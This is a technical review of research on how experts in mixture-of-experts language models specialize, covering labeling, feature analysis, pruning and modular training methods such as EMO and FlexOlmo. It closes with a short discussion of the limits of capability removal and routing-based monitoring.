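The researchers also measured how unusual an expert's tokens are. They sorted the vocabulary into clusters and compared each expert's mix of clusters with the average for its layer. A score of 0 means the two mixes are the same, and 1 means they have no clusters in common. The table shows three OLMoE experts, with scores based on 5,000 clusters.

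| What the expert does, according to its label | F1 | Unusual tokens received | Unusual tokens promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes LaTeX brackets | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Completes terms from role-playing games | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Handles non-Western names and places | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The LaTeX expert receives a fairly ordinary mix of tokens but mostly promotes closing brackets. The role-playing expert mainly receives common words such as "and" and "of", and promotes words such as "dungeon" and "spell". Someone who looked only at the tokens these two experts receive would probably not guess what they do, so examining the tokens they promote has an advantage over the routing counts in the last section.

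Herbst and colleagues also argue that experts handle narrow tasks rather than broad domains, because the scores are higher with small clusters than with large ones. The LaTeX expert's output scores only 0.05 with ten clusters. Scores would rise somewhat with smaller clusters anyway, since merging clusters can hide a difference between two experts but can't create one. But a general chemistry expert would probably also score well with large clusters, so an increase this steep does suggest that the experts' tasks are narrow.

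### Triggers and targets

A label can describe the text in which an expert activates without describing the expert's effect. Herbst and colleagues therefore used the labels of 30 OLMoE experts to predict what each expert does. For each expert, a language model wrote 20 test cases, each with a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target.

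They ran these sentences through OLMoE and ranked all 64 experts in the layer by how much each one directly raised the target's score. The labeled expert was usually in the top eight and often first. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time.

The numbers are less impressive than they seem. OLMoE runs only eight experts per token and the others contribute nothing, so any selected expert that helps the target at all is automatically in the top eight. The 80% figure is also ordinary, because the router leaves out an average OLMoE expert 87.5% of the time. These experts were therefore active on the wrong sentences slightly more often than an average expert would be.

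The better evidence is that the router consistently chose the labeled expert for sentences that fit its label, when random routing would choose it 12.5% of the time. The labels therefore predict something about new text. The researchers call this a causal test, but they never removed an expert to see whether the model could still predict the target without it. Other experts might have been able to replace it.

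### Matching experts to features

Lasy and colleagues note that text contains far more kinds of fine-grained content than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. If experts specialize in domains, similar kinds, such as anatomy and diseases, should share an expert. Their alternative, the superposed specialization hypothesis, is that an expert specializes in several largely unrelated kinds.

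To find out what each expert handles, researchers used sparse autoencoders to break the residual stream into features, 32,768 for OLMoE and 131,072 for gpt-oss-20b. These features predicted routing better than the current token did. In one layer of OLMoE, the F1 score was 0.74 with the features and 0.56 with the token alone. In gpt-oss-20b, the scores were 0.73 and 0.30.

The next step is to find the features that cause the router to choose a particular expert. For a router that picks k experts, the expert's margin is

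margin = its score − the k-th highest score among the other experts.

The router chooses the expert whenever the expert's margin is positive. In the earlier example with four experts, the scores were 2, 1, −1 and 0, and the router picked two. Expert 2's margin is therefore 1 − 0 = 1. If a feature adds 1.5 to this margin, removing the feature would lower the margin to −0.5, and expert 4 would replace expert 2.

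Removing every feature separately would take too long, so the researchers estimate its effect as

effect = strength of the feature × slope of the margin in the feature's direction.

Each feature's rank depends on its average positive effect over the tokens that go to the expert, minus the average over the tokens that don't. The subtraction lowers the rank of features that push towards the expert just as much when the router doesn't choose it. Each feature can belong to only one expert.

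### Eleven clusters instead of one

Lasy and colleagues then tested whether an expert's features are related. A language model described each feature in words, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert handles one coherent domain, its top 20 features should all fall in one cluster. If the features are random and the clusters are equal in size, the expected number of clusters is

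50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6.

The average was 10.8 for experts in the last layer of OLMoE and 11.3 for experts in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b. An expert's features are therefore more closely related than random features but much more varied than those in a single cluster.

One expert in gpt-oss-20b responds to bruises and other medical conditions, code and mathematical notation, the ends of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. Another responds to both C++ preprocessor directives and "spices and herbs".

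Both reference points are rough. The clusters were probably not equal in size, and unequal clusters would lower the number expected by chance. Expecting a coherent expert to occupy exactly one cluster is also too strict. An expert for medicine in general might have features for drugs, anatomy and hospital records, which could easily fall into three of the 50 clusters. It would help to know how many clusters the top 20 features of an acknowledged subject, such as medicine, fall into. Even so, a single ordinary subject seems unlikely to cover eleven clusters.

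The method also depends on the autoencoder. In the layer of gpt-oss-20b that the autoencoder reconstructed worst, its features predicted routing worse than the strongest residual-stream coordinates did (0.44 against 0.56).

### Why unrelated features might share an expert

Lasy and colleagues suggest that training might put unrelated features in the same expert partly because features that rarely occur together interfere little with each other. For example, recipes seldom contain preprocessor directives, so one expert can use the same neurons for both. Anatomy and diseases often occur together, so putting them in different experts would reduce interference.

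The toy results of Chaudhari and colleagues can fit with superposed specialization because they measured superposition in an expert's weights, while Lasy and colleagues study the router's decisions. Only features that go to the same expert compete for its neurons. The router can reduce that competition by sending each expert features that rarely occur together, so an expert could represent each of its features cleanly even if they are an odd mixture.

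The other reason is load balancing over small batches, which, as described earlier, can leave every expert with pieces of many subjects. Lasy and colleagues note that each OLMoE batch, at 4 million tokens, is a tiny fraction of the training data, but a batch that size can still cover many subjects. The argument works better for the much smaller micro-batches that Qiu and colleagues found most training software uses.

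They did not train any models to test either reason. If the load-balancing argument is right, experts trained with balancing over a large, varied batch should have features in fewer clusters. The balancing method should matter less if interference is the main cause.

### Comparing the explanation scores

Herbst and colleagues and Lasy and colleagues both include automatic explanations, but their scores aren't directly comparable. In the earlier study, half of the test snippets were positive, so answering "yes" every time would give a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. An F1 of 0.8 is therefore less impressive than it sounds, though not trivial. For example, the judge could reach it by getting 16 of the 20 snippets right.

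Lasy and colleagues used a harder test. For each expert, they chose 15 passages where the router used it and 85 where it didn't, so always answering "yes" would score only 0.26. They based their explanations on each expert's top 45 features. For each feature, they gave a language model passages where the feature was active, including some where the router chose the expert and some where it didn't. The model then summarized when the router uses the expert. They also tested the labeling method of Herbst and colleagues and a list of the 100 tokens that most often go to each expert.

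| Explanation | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Label from the strongest effects | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Summary of 45 features | 0.49 | 0.60 |

On OLMoE, the labels did worse than the token lists, and 19% of them scored zero. The drop from 0.8 is large, and the share of positive snippets explains only part of it. The new test also required a closer match between the label and the context, but the most important difference is probably which passages the tests used.

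The original labels and their test snippets both came from the expert's 40 strongest snippets. Two million tokens make 62,500 snippets of 32 tokens, so these 40 are the top 0.06%. A label can describe them perfectly without describing what the expert does on the rest.

An average OLMoE expert handles one token in eight. Role-playing games certainly make up much less than an eighth of all text, so most of the tokens the "role-playing expert" handles must come from other text, unless the router uses it far less than the average expert. The same is true of Qwen3's expert for Iranian districts, since an average expert in that model handles one token in 16.

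One failed label, which scored 0.18, described an OLMoE expert as predicting verbs of "achievement and overcoming". The examples included a few striking words such as "defeat" and "prevail", but the expert was also active for ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call".

One argument for the labels is that an expert's strongest effects may matter more than its weak ones. The router can send a token to an expert that adds almost nothing to it, and the harder test gives that token the same weight as any other. A fairer test would sample tokens from the whole range of effects and give more weight to those the expert affects most.

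The feature summaries are not complete explanations either. On gpt-oss-20b, their precision was 0.47, so more than half of their matches were wrong. They are also long lists of alternatives, and longer lists score better. Going from 25 to 45 features added about 90 tokens to the average summary and about 0.03 to its score.

On the evidence so far, Lasy and colleagues are probably closer to the truth about everything an expert handles. But their evidence concerns what makes the router choose an expert, and they leave open the possibility that unrelated inputs need the same operation. The LaTeX expert, for example, receives many different tokens and mostly promotes brackets. Removing an expert and checking whether the damage goes beyond its labeled task could settle the question, but neither study did this.

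### Domain neurons in many experts

If experts mix unrelated work, individual neurons within them might still specialize. Zhou and colleagues measured how important each neuron in an expert is for a sample of text:

importance = ‖w‖ × √((p₁a₁)² + (p₂a₂)² + …).

The sum covers all tokens in the sample. For each token, a is the neuron's activation and p is the router's weight on its expert, which is 0 if the router didn't choose that expert. ‖w‖ is the length of the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the output. Suppose this length is 2 and the expert receives two tokens, with activations of 6 and 10 and router weights of 0.5 and 0.4. The products are 3 and 4, so the importance is 2 × √(3² + 4²) = 10.

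The overlaps in the last section, 58% to 74% within a domain and 15% to 24% between domains, are for the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer. Random sets of that size would share about 6% of their neurons.

Part of this pattern comes from the router, since a neuron can't be important for a domain if its expert rarely receives the domain's tokens. A domain's top neurons are also concentrated in a minority of experts. In five of the six models, a tenth of the experts held between 64% and 74% of these neurons, and in the sixth, Qwen1.5-MoE, a tenth held 42%.

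Routing explains only part of the overlap in neurons between samples from the same domain. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, two such samples shared 66% of their top neurons. If each expert had contributed the same number of neurons, chosen at random, they would have shared only 38%. So the samples tend to use the same neurons within each expert, as well as the same experts.

Different domains, such as code and medicine, also seem to use partly different neurons within the same expert. If an expert's neurons had the same order of importance in every domain, different domains would share 29% to 49% of their top neurons, depending on the model. They actually share 15% to 24%.

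### The same tokens in different domains

Vocabulary alone doesn't explain these overlaps. The table shows the results for four of the six models when Zhou and colleagues counted only tokens that occurred in every sample.

| Model | Same domain, all tokens | Different domains, all tokens | Same domain, shared tokens | Different domains, shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66% | 16% | 72% | 29% |
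| GLM-4.7-Flash | 70% | 19% | 75% | 33% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 58% | 15% | 74% | 36% |
| OLMoE | 74% | 24% | 86% | 48% |

Different domains shared many more neurons when the tokens were the same, so vocabulary explains some of the original gap between same-domain and different-domain overlap. But 74% to 91% of that gap remained across the six models.

This control is narrow because only 6 to 11 kinds of token occurred in every sample. Some of the samples are in Chinese, so most of these tokens are probably punctuation, digits and line breaks. The control suggests that a comma in code and a comma in a medical text involve different neurons, but it provides little evidence about whether the same is true of content words such as "function" or "cell".

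### Removing a domain's neurons

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the models need these neurons by removing the top 10% for one domain at a time and running the model on tasks from that domain. Without the top code neurons, all six models scored 0.4% or less on two programming tests. Qwen3.6, for example, had scored 96% and 92% before the removal. Removing the top mathematics neurons reduced accuracy on arithmetic word problems to about 1% or less. Removing a random 10% of neurons never lowered a score by more than 16 points.

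These tests show that the neurons are necessary, but not that they are specialized. The researchers tested each damaged model only on tasks from the domain whose neurons they had removed. A model that has lost its top code neurons might also fail at Chinese or medicine, which would suggest that those neurons are important in general rather than specific to code.

One reason to suspect this is that, in the smaller sets of 6.25%, only 28% to 40% of a group's top neurons were exclusive to it. The rest were also top neurons for at least one of the other eight groups of text, though some of those groups covered the same subject in a different format. A double dissociation would require, for instance, that removing the code neurons spares Chinese and removing the Chinese neurons spares code. The researchers could test this with the models they have already damaged.

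### Experts or neurons as the unit

Zhou and colleagues present their results as reconciling the two sides of the debate over expert specialization. An expert can contain neurons for several domains but have more than its share for one of them. The router then tends to send it more of that domain's tokens, even though the expert doesn't specialize in that domain. This plausibly explains why some studies find domain preferences and others find experts that seem to have no subject.

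The neuron study doesn't settle the disagreement between Herbst and colleagues and Lasy and colleagues, because it compares a few broad domains, chosen in advance, in two formats. It can show that an expert serves both code and medicine, but not whether the expert's code neurons perform one task, such as closing brackets, or fifty unrelated ones. It mostly changes the unit of analysis from the expert to a set of neurons spread over many experts.

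That change makes MoE models look more like dense ones. Han and colleagues found that tasks of the same kind depend on overlapping sets of neurons in dense models, which have no experts. The boundaries between experts may therefore have little to do with why neurons specialize by domain.

The neurons within an expert can also change while the expert as a whole seems stable. Zhou and colleagues compared checkpoints from OLMoE's main training run. The ranking of whole experts by importance was almost the same between successive checkpoints, with a typical correlation of 0.99. For individual neurons, the correlation was 0.94 between successive checkpoints and only 0.34 between the first and last. Totals over many neurons are naturally steadier than single neurons, but the neuron ranking also changed between checkpoints where routing had barely changed. A label written for an expert early in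 training could therefore be out of date by the end, even if the router still used the expert about as often.

An auditor who wants to remove a skill could delete a whole expert or selected neurons across many experts. Deleting OLMoE's role-playing expert would also remove whatever else it does for the other tokens it receives. Deleting neurons could be more precise, but the sets that Zhou and colleagues found still overlap between domains, and nobody has measured how much deleting them would impair the model's other abilities.

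## Training experts to divide the work by subject

A practical test of modularity is to keep only the experts a model needs for one subject, discard the rest and measure how much the model's performance drops. Engineers already run versions of this test on ordinary MoE models, because storing fewer experts saves memory.

### Ranking experts for one subject

Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, pruned DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 256 routed experts per layer. Their method, EASY-EP, runs the model on 25 sample problems from a subject, together with the model's own answers. For each token, every active expert earns

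router's weight × length of the expert's output × (1 − similarity),

where the similarity is between the token's hidden state before and after the routed experts act on it. The last factor is close to 0 for tokens that the experts hardly change. EASY-EP adds up these amounts over all the tokens and keeps the experts with the highest totals in each layer.

*REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the last factor and averages over the tokens that the router sends to the expert. Suppose expert A handles 10 tokens and scores 2 on each, while expert B handles 100 tokens and scores 0.5 on each. B has the higher total (50 against 20), but A has the higher average, so REAP would keep A. Averaging is meant to protect specialists that the router rarely chooses.

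DeepSeek-R1 averaged 67.2% on eight tests with all of its experts and 66.6% with only half of them, chosen separately for each subject. The average fell to 17.4% with a random half and to 31.6% with the half that the router used most often. How often the router picks an expert therefore seems to be a poor measure of how much the model's performance depends on that expert.

With only a quarter of the experts, the average fell to 45.2%, and the losses were uneven. Accuracy fell from 77.1% to 72.8% on competition mathematics, but from 92.7% to 26.6% on medical exam questions. Dong and colleagues suspect that heavy pruning damages a reasoning model's ability to write long answers. The medical drop probably wasn't caused by discarding experts that held the medical knowledge, because DeepSeek-V3, a model without R1's long written reasoning, still got 84.6% of the same questions right with a quarter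 of its experts, down from 87.5%.

The results depend heavily on the sample text used to choose which experts to keep. With general web text, DeepSeek-R1 scored zero on both mathematics and coding after losing half its experts. Lasby and colleagues saw a similar collapse in coding, and some of their pruned models no longer wrote anything coherent. Different kinds of text therefore depend to some extent on different experts, even in models that nobody trained to be modular.

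### Experts that serve several subjects

The experts left in a model that still does well at mathematics after pruning may also be enough for many other subjects. When Dong and colleagues kept only the half of DeepSeek-R1's experts that were best for mathematics, the model still scored 46% on coding (63% before), 46% on the medical questions and 58% on finance (82% before). The half chosen for science scored 65% on competition mathematics.

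To find out what each subject's experts contribute, Dong and colleagues listed the top 128 experts in each layer for mathematics, coding and science, and then removed the experts that appeared on only one subject's list.

| Experts removed | Mathematics | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 63.3% | 70.9% |
| Those only on the mathematics list | 67.3% | 65.3% | 69.2% |
| Those only on the coding list | 78.7% | 55.7% | 71.7% |
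| Those only on the science list | 79.3% | 61.1% | 59.1% |

Removing the experts exclusive to one subject mainly hurt that subject, which is a double dissociation for every pair of subjects. This is better evidence of specialization by subject than routing counts. But the model still kept between 83% and 88% of its original score in each subject after losing all of that subject's exclusive experts, so most of the ability must lie in experts that the subjects share or in other parts of the model.

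Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, used a stricter removal test. They studied Command A+, an open model with 218 billion parameters and 128 routed experts per layer, eight of which are used for each token. Before removing any experts, they used the routing data to pick 16 each for Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general knowledge. A group counted as a module if removing it harmed performance on its own kind of text more than removing 16 random experts did, and harmed performance on every other kind at most a third as much as on its own.

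| Group removed | Rise in loss on its own text | Same for random experts (upper range) | Largest rise elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) |
| General knowledge | 0.10 | 0.19 | – |

Only Arabic passed once Salomone and colleagues allowed for sampling error. Its perplexity rose from 8.2 to 49. Spanish and code were so close to the one-third limit that tiny changes would decide whether they passed. Mathematics passed on the raw figures, but when they measured correct answers instead of loss, removing the mathematics experts lowered scores by 16 points on mathematics and 11 on a general reasoning test. These tests were small, with only 25 mathematics problems.

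The study may underestimate how modular Command A+ is. It appears to have removed experts with the same 16 numbers from every layer, although experts that share a number across layers are unrelated. Choosing experts separately in each layer, as Dong and colleagues did, might have produced cleaner groups.

Whole experts may also be the wrong units to remove. Zhou and colleagues pruned GLM-4.7-Flash by selecting which neurons to keep across all its experts, based on their importance in several domains. When they kept three quarters of the neurons, the model averaged 2.9 points more on eleven tests than it did with REAP, which removes whole experts. This fits their earlier finding that the neurons for a domain are spread over many experts, which also contain neurons for other domains.

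### One pool of experts per document

In an ordinary MoE model, experts for common words and punctuation are useful in every document, so a small set of experts can rarely process a whole document well. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, May 2026) changed the training to prevent this. It assumed that most documents are about one subject, and required the router to select every token's experts from a pool shared by the whole document. The method needs document boundaries but no subject labels.

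The router gives every token a probability for each expert, as usual. The method averages these probabilities over the document and puts the d experts with the highest averages into the pool. It then rescales each token's probabilities for the experts in the pool to add up to 1 and sends the token to its top k experts within the pool.

Suppose a layer has four experts, each token uses one, and the pool holds two. A very short document reads "The cell divides".

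| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| cell | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| divides | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

An ordinary router would send "The" to expert 4, which might handle articles in every kind of text. Here the pool contains only experts 1 and 2, so their probabilities for "The" become 0.10/0.30 = 0.33 and 0.20/0.30 = 0.67. The word goes to expert 2, which learns to handle "the" in biology. In a legal contract with a different pool, other experts would learn to handle it. Each pool therefore has to learn everything its documents need, including grammar.

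The pool size d also has to vary. Wang, Bhagia and Min picked it at random for each document, from eight experts (the number each token uses) up to all the routed experts. In a shorter training run with a fixed pool of 32, the model scored 36.6% on MMLU with 32 experts, but 29.6% with eight and 33.6% with all of them. With random sizes, the scores were 37.0%, 33.7% and 38.1%, respectively.

Load balancing over small batches would make it harder for different documents to use different pools of experts, so Wang, Bhagia and Min balanced the load over many documents at once, as Qiu and colleagues had proposed. Training was unstable without this change.

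### Keeping an eighth of the experts

The main EMO model has 14 billion parameters and uses 1 billion of them per token. Each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained it on 1 trillion tokens. For comparison, they also trained a standard MoE model with the same architecture on the same data.

They then divided MMLU and a harder version, MMLU-Pro, into subjects such as physics, law and history. For each subject, they ranked the experts by their average router probability on sample questions and kept only the top ones. With 25% of the experts left, EMO lost about 1 percentage point and the standard model about 10. With 12.5%, EMO lost about 3 points and the standard model about 15.

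On MMLU, EMO scored 42.8% with all 128 experts, 41.4% with 32, 39.9% with 16 and 36.1% with eight. The standard model started at 42.4%, so a loss of 15 points would leave it at 27.4%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Using EASY-EP to choose which of the standard model's experts to keep helped when many remained, but the score still fell sharply when few did. With eight experts, the standard model answered a word problem about two friends' sleep by repeating "2005", while EMO solved it.

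Modularity seems to have a small cost when the whole model is in use.

| Test | EMO | Standard MoE |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.1 | 63.9 |
| Five question-answering tests | 57.9 | 59.7 |
| MMLU | 42.8 | 42.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 18.5 | 19.3 |
| GSM8k | 12.0 | 13.9 |

EMO is lower than the other model on four of the five lines, although Wang, Bhagia and Min describe the two as matching. The gap is probably real, because EMO was also lower on the same four lines in an earlier pair of models trained on 130 billion tokens. One possible cause is that the pool depends on the whole document during training, including text the model hasn't processed yet. The pool could therefore give the model information about later text that isn't available when it generates text.

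The averages for small sets of experts also leave out the miscellaneous questions in the "other" category of MMLU and MMLU-Pro. On those questions, the small sets did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch, at least in the 130-billion-token versions. One would expect this if EMO's experts divide the work by subject, because miscellaneous questions don't belong to any one pool.

Developers might be able to add some of this modularity to an existing model. When Wang, Bhagia and Min trained the standard model with document pools for a final 50 billion tokens, it scored 35.4% on MMLU with 16 experts. That is well below EMO's 39.9%, but EMO trained with document pools for about 20 times as long.

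### Subjects instead of prepositions

Wang, Bhagia and Min examined how the experts divided the work by sorting the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents into 32 clusters, based on the tokens' routing probabilities. A language model then described each cluster. In the standard model, the clusters were mostly types of word, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, and each document's tokens were spread across many clusters. EMO's clusters included health, news reporting, US politics and reviews of films and music, and most tokens from a document fell into the same cluster.

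Part of this difference follows from the training rule, which makes tokens in the same document use the same experts. But the rule doesn't require two documents about health to share a pool. The router learned to group them, probably because similar documents have similar hidden states.

Wang, Bhagia and Min also ran a larger comparison on 20 million web documents already sorted into 24 categories. They averaged the router's probabilities for each category and scored how similar the averages were, with 1 meaning identical routing. Most pairs of categories scored above 0.6 in the standard model, while in EMO different categories typically scored below 0.4, especially in later layers. EMO also routed related subjects more similarly than unrelated ones. The early layers of both models showed little division by subject, which agrees with Rossigneux and Haroun's finding that separate groups worked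 better in the later layers of their image classifiers.

### Assigning subjects by hand

Developers can also decide in advance which expert gets which subject. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) gave each labeled domain its own expert in language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. They could later add an expert for a new domain or remove one to restrict access to an unwanted domain.

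Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, made three copies of the dense model Llama-2 7B and trained them separately on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. They then used the feed-forward layers of the three copies and the original as four experts, averaged the other weights, and trained the combined model on all the data so that it could learn to route. The combined model averaged 27.4% on mathematics tests, compared with 8.6% for the original, and 34.0% on coding tests, compared with 16.8%.

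Sukhbaatar and colleagues conclude that the experts' specialization only partly remained after the joint training. Without load balancing, the router relied heavily on the mathematics expert and almost never used the code expert. With load balancing, the code expert became the most used one for mathematics as well as code. An auditor who deleted the "mathematics expert" would therefore be relying on a name that describes the expert's earlier training better than its current use.

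Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed *FlexOlmo* for organizations that want to contribute to a model without handing over their data, so it avoids joint training on the separate datasets. Each data owner starts with the same public model, adds one expert and trains it alongside the public expert. The public expert and the attention layers stay frozen. The owner also trains the new expert's row of the router matrix. Because every new expert was trained with the same frozen public expert, the developers can then combine the experts by stacking their router rows.

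The full version has seven such experts and the public one, and uses four of the eight for each token. It averaged 52.4 over all the tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. A smaller version with four datasets scored 47.8. A standard MoE model trained on the same data together scored 46.3 with the same computation and 51.5 with twice as much, so keeping the datasets apart lowers performance when computation is plentiful.

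Removing a FlexOlmo expert deletes everything the model learned from the owner's data, because no other part of the model was trained on that data. Removing an EMO expert doesn't guarantee this. When Shi, Bhagia and colleagues removed FlexOlmo's news expert, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks.

The guarantee covers only the data, not the abilities learned from it. The public model was trained on text from which a classifier had removed news articles, yet it scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full FlexOlmo. A model without the news expert has never seen the news owner's articles but can probably still write a decent news story. Mathematics depended much more on the added data, with the public model scoring 8.2 and FlexOlmo 48.5. The effect of removing an expert on an ability depends on how much the model could learn about it from other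 data.

Wang, Bhagia and Min object to assigning subjects by hand because labels for the training text are often ambiguous or hard to obtain, and because a fixed list of domains makes a model difficult to adapt to new domains.

### Sharper routing and narrower experts

*ModuleFormer* (2023) adds a loss that rewards clear routing choices and even use of the experts overall, without using labels or document boundaries. The loss is much like the routing loss of Rossigneux and Haroun, but it applies to tokens instead of images. Wang, Bhagia and Min tried to reproduce the method, but their model did no better than a standard MoE model and got much worse with fewer than 40% of its experts.

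This is probably because the loss treats each token separately. A router that sends all articles to one expert and all prepositions to another is decisive and balanced, which fully satisfies the loss. The loss doesn't reward sending all the tokens of a biology paper to the same expert.

*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) uses very large numbers of experts to try to make each one narrow enough to have a single meaning. If a layer has enough experts, unrelated features no longer need to share one, which addresses the problem Lasy and colleagues found in ordinary MoE models. But a subject such as biology would then be spread over many tiny experts, and an auditor would still have to find them all. Wang, Bhagia and Min note that methods of this kind don't ensure that a set of experts can work without the rest.

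### Removing or monitoring a capability

Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest several safety uses for EMO as future directions, but report no tests of them. A company could switch off the experts for gambling or adult content in a product for children, or make the biomedical experts available only in some settings. Developers could also monitor which experts are active and look more closely if, say, a mathematics answer strongly activates the experts for creative writing.

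The published results cover keeping a subject's experts and don't show what removing them would do. Even if 16 of EMO's 128 experts are enough for biology, the other 112 might also encode a good deal of it. The random pool sizes make this fairly likely. The average pool contained more than half of the routed experts, and only about a fifth of documents had a pool of 32 or fewer, so most biology documents could train many experts outside the top 16. The attention layers and the shared expert, which were trained on every document, would also remain after the removal.

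Each of EMO's expert pools has to handle grammar and common words itself. Removing the experts for one subject should therefore hurt performance on other subjects less than it would in a standard model, where every subject may rely on the same expert for prepositions.

Evidence from ordinary models is not very encouraging. DeepSeek-R1 kept most of its ability in each subject after losing that subject's exclusive experts, and in Command A+ only Arabic could be removed cleanly. Salomone and colleagues did not test groups related to safety. A language with its own script is probably much easier to separate than dangerous biology, which shares most of its vocabulary and reasoning with ordinary biology.

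A company could instead deploy only the experts its product needs. This would remove far more of the model, but the DeepSeek-R1 experts chosen for mathematics could still write code, and Wang, Bhagia and Min don't report how well EMO's sets of experts perform outside their own subjects. Anyone with the weights could also retrain the model. A short round of training raised an eight-expert set of EMO from 6.9% to 23.3% on GSM8k, close to the 27.8% that the full model reached with the same training. Small sets of experts can evidently learn quickly, and retraining might restore a removed skill just as quickly.

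Removal would be fairly easy to test directly because EMO and its standard counterpart are both public. A researcher could remove the top biology experts from each model, compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random experts, and check whether accuracy falls to chance on biology but holds up on other subjects. Briefly retraining the models on biology would then show how easily the knowledge returns. The result might not carry over to stronger models, since EMO solves only 12% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8k and is unlikely to have many dangerous skills.

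A more basic limit on monitoring is that routing by subject reveals little about a user's purpose. A nurse and an attacker who ask how a virus spreads would probably activate the same experts. EMO also tends to settle into a routing pattern after the first token of a document and often keeps it to the end. If a conversation begins with recipes and moves on to explosives, the router might keep using the cooking experts for some time.
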